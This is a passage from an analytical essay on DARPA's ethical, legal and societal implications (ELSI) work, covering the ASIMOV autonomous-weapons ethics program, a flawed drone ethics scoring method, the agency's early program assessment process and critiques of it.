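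In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven performers, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and a research center of RTX, the company formerly called Raytheon. It said that a "robust advisory group of diverse stakeholders" was guiding the program, but did not name any members. A philosopher from a rejected team complained to The New Republic that DARPA was paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a longtime critic of autonomous weapons, objected that ethics isn't quantitative and that people develop moral character by learning from their mistakes. Crootof replied that DARPA did not necessarily think a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to find out.

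The complaint about weapons makers is fair, though DARPA has some safeguards. A government team evaluates the tests, and another of the seven performers is the University of New South Wales. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in the university's school of humanities and social sciences, leads its team, which includes members of the law faculty, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). An independent ELSI group would be another safeguard, but outsiders can't judge its independence without knowing who is in it.

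Work by Kitware, another performer, shows what the advisors might have to review. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded paper co-written by Kitware researchers, divides the Pentagon's five principles into 135 things that a simulation can check. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognized objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in easy conditions, and the paper concludes that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

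This result is useful because a test of mission success alone would have missed the problem. For each group of checks, the score is the difficulty of the easiest check the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passed. A drone's score can therefore rise when it does worse, which would mislead a commander who saw only the score. In the paper's example, a drone passes checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 66%.

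The paper's example of "ethical difficulty" is also rather narrow, because it depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, which determine how well a drone can see. The experiments did vary the number of civilians and how close they were, but seeing a civilian clearly does not settle whether an attack nearby would be justified. An ethicist could reasonably object to both the score and the definition. Diller and colleagues mention neither ASIMOV nor an ELSI group, so it is unclear whether any advisor saw the scoring before publication or helped add the bystander check.

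## The assessment introduced for new programs in 2024

DARPA chose Safe Genes, URSA and In the Moment for a podcast episode on ethical advice that ran through a whole program, according to its *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024). The agency starts more than three programs in an average month. Most programs had no panel, and having one depended largely on whether somebody at the agency wanted it.

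In a May 2022 talk, Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director at the time, said that researchers must consider the ethical, legal, and societal implications (ELSI) of every new technology, according to NSI's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins Kick-off for the New SMA Series* (2022). A year later, DARPA issued a request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), asking outside experts how to do this. They had four weeks to reply in at most four pages. Among other things, DARPA asked whether an ethics process built for one field would work in another, which matters to an agency that funds both gene editing and drones. It also asked what changes when civilians, or people outside the United States, might use a military technology.

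DARPA's *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications* describes a one-year pilot post. Applications closed a week before the replies were due, so the replies can't have prompted DARPA to create the job. The scholar would help shape the agency's ELSI work, advise on programs in development and do independent research. Crootof, who had mostly studied accountability for accidents in war, started around January 2024, in what Tompkins called the "Year of ELSI".

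Crootof describes the job as making explicit what was already happening implicitly at DARPA. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), Tompkins also wanted DARPA programs to produce the information policymakers need. She said that without it, policymakers tend toward extremes, such as banning a technology.

### The assessment step by step

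Crootof, who designed the assessment, gave the fullest public account of it in the July 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues. She said the process covered every predecisional program, but she also said it was still "becoming common across all programs", so some had probably not gone through it yet. DARPA was still working out when to hold the assessment, because each of its six technical offices has its own procedures.

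Suppose a program manager wants to develop a wearable medical device. The assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The advisor learns what problem the program is meant to solve and which approaches the team is considering.
2. The advisor and the team discuss what will come up while the program is running. If there will be animal experiments, the team has to follow the rules for them. The device would also eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the team can plan for that now instead of finding out later that a working device doesn't meet the FDA's requirements.
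3. They then assume that the program meets all its technical goals and that someone puts the device to use. For the near term, they identify who would deploy it, who would use it and who else it would affect, which could include whole industries.
4. For the long term, they ask how the technology might change military strategy, what countermeasures others might develop, and what training and supply chains it would require.
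5. The advisor draws up recommendations, and the assessment puts the conversation on record.

Some recommendations are simply to consult someone, such as DARPA's privacy and security staff or the general counsel, who can explain a legal distinction. A manager could do this in an afternoon without changing the program. Other recommendations affect the program's design. Crootof gives the example of making price a measure of success for a technology that could help many people. Performers would then have a reason to look for cheap components from the start, and a team with an excellent but unaffordable device could fail to advance to the next phase.

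The advisor can also recommend a workshop, or a continuing working group that includes people the technology would affect. So the assessment doesn't necessarily replace panels like URSA's, and could lead a program to create one.

### The example of PUMP

PUMP (Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps), the program on silent submarine propulsion, shows what a good result might look like. A magnetohydrodynamic drive runs an electric current through seawater inside a magnetic field, which pushes the water backward without a propeller.

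An advisor assessing PUMP would first have to understand why the military wants a quieter submarine and how strong the magnets need to be. The most urgent question for the program would be how far the magnetic field extends, because the danger to sea life and the risk of setting off a mine both depend on it. The obvious recommendation is to require performers to measure it. A long-term question might be what rivals would do if they could no longer hear American submarines. They would presumably look for another way to find the submarines, and might be able to detect a strong magnetic field.

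But PUMP can't show that the assessment works, because its manager had already planned the environmental research before Crootof came to DARPA.

The assessment is more useful for managers who would otherwise miss a problem. Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that when managers are asked about a possible problem, they tend either to explain what they are already doing about it or to start taking notes. Crootof did not say how many managers fell into each group, which would help show how much the process adds.

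### Later conversations and outside experts

People at DARPA can also start a conversation themselves, at any stage. Some came to Crootof with an idea they were still struggling with, and others when a program was 95% complete and something unexpected had happened. Crootof's catchphrase for this is "early and often". A late conversation can be useful because a technology may not take the form its designers expected. For example, if the wearable device turned out to work only as an implant, the team would have to think about surgery and what happens to the implant when a soldier leaves the military.

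But only the early assessment is standard. The later conversations seem to depend on someone noticing a problem and asking for help, and a manager who misses a problem won't ask. The committee that advised DARPA in 2014 wanted repeated checks even on projects that raised no concerns at first.

One scholar could not do all the assessments alone. About 50 new programs a year means roughly one assessment a week, and more if some ideas are assessed but never approved. No single person has the expertise either, as Crootof admitted. Crootof therefore trained outside experts to consult on particular programs and invited others to volunteer by email. The content of the training isn't public. When DARPA advertised for the next visiting scholar, with a deadline of June 2024, it wrote that the scholar would work with "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator", so by then DARPA had at least begun to plan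 a permanent staff.

These advisors see a program earlier than most of their predecessors did, but they probably can't discuss it publicly. Crootof was not allowed to discuss predecisional programs in public, and the same rule presumably applies to outside consultants. Members of the Living Foundries committee, by contrast, could discuss their work with anyone. If a manager ignores an advisor's objection at this stage, the advisor has nobody outside DARPA to take it to.

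### Objections to the approach

Crootof worried that people would think of ELSI as having one conversation and filling out a worksheet, and said this "would be a failure". Crootof therefore tried to change the agency's culture so that managers, technical staff and performers all ask ELSI questions throughout a program. Each will miss something, but they are unlikely to all miss the same thing.

This is sensible, but lasting change is hard at DARPA because managers leave after two to four years and the visiting scholar after one. Crootof saw an advantage in the turnover, since a new scholar could drop whatever wasn't working, but they could also drop something useful. Even a dull worksheet has some value because it stays in the file when the manager leaves, and the next manager can read why the program has to measure a magnetic field.

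Another objection concerns incentives. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answered DARPA's 2023 request with a proposal for forecasting the risks of new programs. DARPA could give this work to a dedicated team, the Tech Council or program managers, but the think tank's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) warned that managers might face "pressure to downplay the risks of the projects they champion."

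That warning was about forecasts and came before the assessment. The assessment partly addresses it by bringing in an advisor who isn't trying to get the program approved. But the advisor learns about the program from the manager's team, and the manager decides what to do with the recommendations. The assessment's effect depends heavily on whether the officials who approve programs also see it, because a manager who rejected a recommendation might then have to explain why. It is unclear from Crootof's public accounts whether they do.

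The think tank wanted DARPA to estimate the probability of risks, such as an adversary stealing, copying or misusing a technology within a given period, and to have security experts review the estimates. Most of the forecasts would cover a short enough period that the forecaster would still be at DARPA when it ended. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance to each of 20 events, such as a rival country demonstrating a similar device within two years, DARPA would have some reason to trust the forecaster's other estimates if about six of the events happened, but not if 15 did. The comment cites research in which an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by about 14% over a year.

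A conversation produces no such track record, and the questions Crootof has published for advisors cover how someone might misuse a technology but not how likely that is. However, forecasting is weaker on long-term effects, because nobody can assign a probability to a use that nobody has thought of. At a July 2024 summit covered by DefenseScoop, Tompkins said, much as Crootof has, that the early internet's builders foresaw online gaming but never imagined social media. The Institute for Progress wanted DARPA to consult widely first to identify the risks, which is close to what the assessment does, so the two methods could easily be combined.

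A second comment, the Institute for Progress's *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023), argued that much of the most advanced research now happens in private companies. It recommended that DARPA fund safeguards that competing companies neglect, and help get them adopted. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which costs companies money, and they do it inconsistently. An assessment of DARPA's own programs doesn't directly address risks from companies' research.

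Crootof points out that spotting a concern can lead to a new program, such as Intrinsic Cognitive Security, which studies how to protect augmented reality headsets from attacks that could, for example, make the wearer sick. But that program was under way before Crootof arrived, and its manager told Crootof that he had never thought of it as an ELSI program. If all research on security or waste reduction counts as ELSI, as Crootof suggested to Frazier and colleagues, DARPA could claim a lot of ELSI work even if its advisors had changed nothing.

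The broadest objection is to DARPA's structure. The Regulatory Review's 2022 essay *Does DARPA’s Legal Structure Lead to Ethical Lapses?* describes how special hiring and contracting powers, short terms and light supervision let the agency move quickly, and reports critics' concern that this autonomy creates ethical pitfalls. The essay wrongly calls DARPA an independent agency, and its examples, such as brain implants for soldiers and fighter planes flown by AI, are controversial ambitions rather than proven lapses. Still, the assessment does not meet the objection, because it leaves all those powers in place. Crootof's view that DARPA's staff should be morally but not legally answerable is a reasonable argument against suing program managers, but a less convincing one against closer supervision, which Congress or the Department of War could provide without making anyone liable. In 2021 the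 Congressional Research Service listed DARPA's handling of ethical, legal and social considerations among the issues Congress might want to consider.

### Whether an assessment can stop a program

An assessment cannot stop a program, because it ends in recommendations and the agency's leadership decides what to approve. However, the advisor and the team can consider whether a program should exist. Frazier asked Crootof about OPTIMA, a $78 million program to develop more efficient AI chips, which some people might see as feeding an arms race. He wanted to know whether advisors could ask if DARPA should pursue such a program at all, or whether they arrived after that decision was made. Crootof said it was both. The advisor and the team compare the program's benefits and risks with those of what others are already doing, and consider what would happen if DARPA did not go ahead.

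This comparison can support a program or weaken the case for it. If companies will soon make equally efficient chips, DARPA's program adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit and may not be worth the money. In practice, the argument that a rival will build something anyway is probably very persuasive at an agency whose job is to keep the United States ahead.

No assessment is publicly known to have stopped a program. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because DARPA doesn't announce the ideas it drops at this stage and advisors can't discuss them. Even people inside the agency might find it hard to tell, since managers often abandon or rework their first idea for other reasons. DARPA could show outsiders roughly how often assessments make a difference, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many it holds each year and how many led to a changed or abandoned plan.

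### The record since January 2025

The second visiting scholar was due to start in December 2024 or January 2025. In July 2024 DARPA was interviewing candidates, and Crootof hoped more scholars would follow in 2026 and 2027. DARPA does not appear to have publicly named a successor. The agency's leadership has since changed, and it is unclear whether the new leaders have kept, altered or ended the assessment. Some ethics research continued. In January 2025 ASU News reported a new multiyear contract under ASIMOV, which has its own plans for an ELSI group, but this was advice within a program DARPA had already approved.

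Recent solicitations don't show whether the assessment is working. The main text of DARPA's *Biological Technologies* (2025), an open call for biological research, does not mention ELSI, though it does require proposers to follow the rules for research on people and animals. DARPA judges these proposals on technical merit, contribution to its mission, and cost and schedule. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2025) and its successor of the same name (2026) use the same three criteria. But all three are general invitations, and the two from the Defense Sciences Office are for ideas that its existing programs don't cover. The assessment is for particular programs that a manager is designing, so its results wouldn't necessarily appear in general invitations even if it were working well.

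DARPA's *CoasterChase* (2025) is a better test because it describes a single program that raises obvious ethical questions. The program aims to develop a swallowable capsule that would stay in a soldier's small intestine for at least five days and stimulate nerves there to change how the body responds to stress. DARPA planned to spend up to $25 million and test the capsule in animals before handing it to government partners for the first human studies.

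In its description of the program's purpose and structure, DARPA requires performers to measure what happens when the capsule stimulates the wrong nerves and to study how the effects differ by age and sex. An ELSI advisor could have suggested these requirements, but so could any careful neuroscientist, and the wording does not show which. The description does not discuss whether a soldier could refuse the capsule, though researchers had asked a similar question about nerve stimulation years earlier at the Targeted Neuroplasticity Training kickoff.
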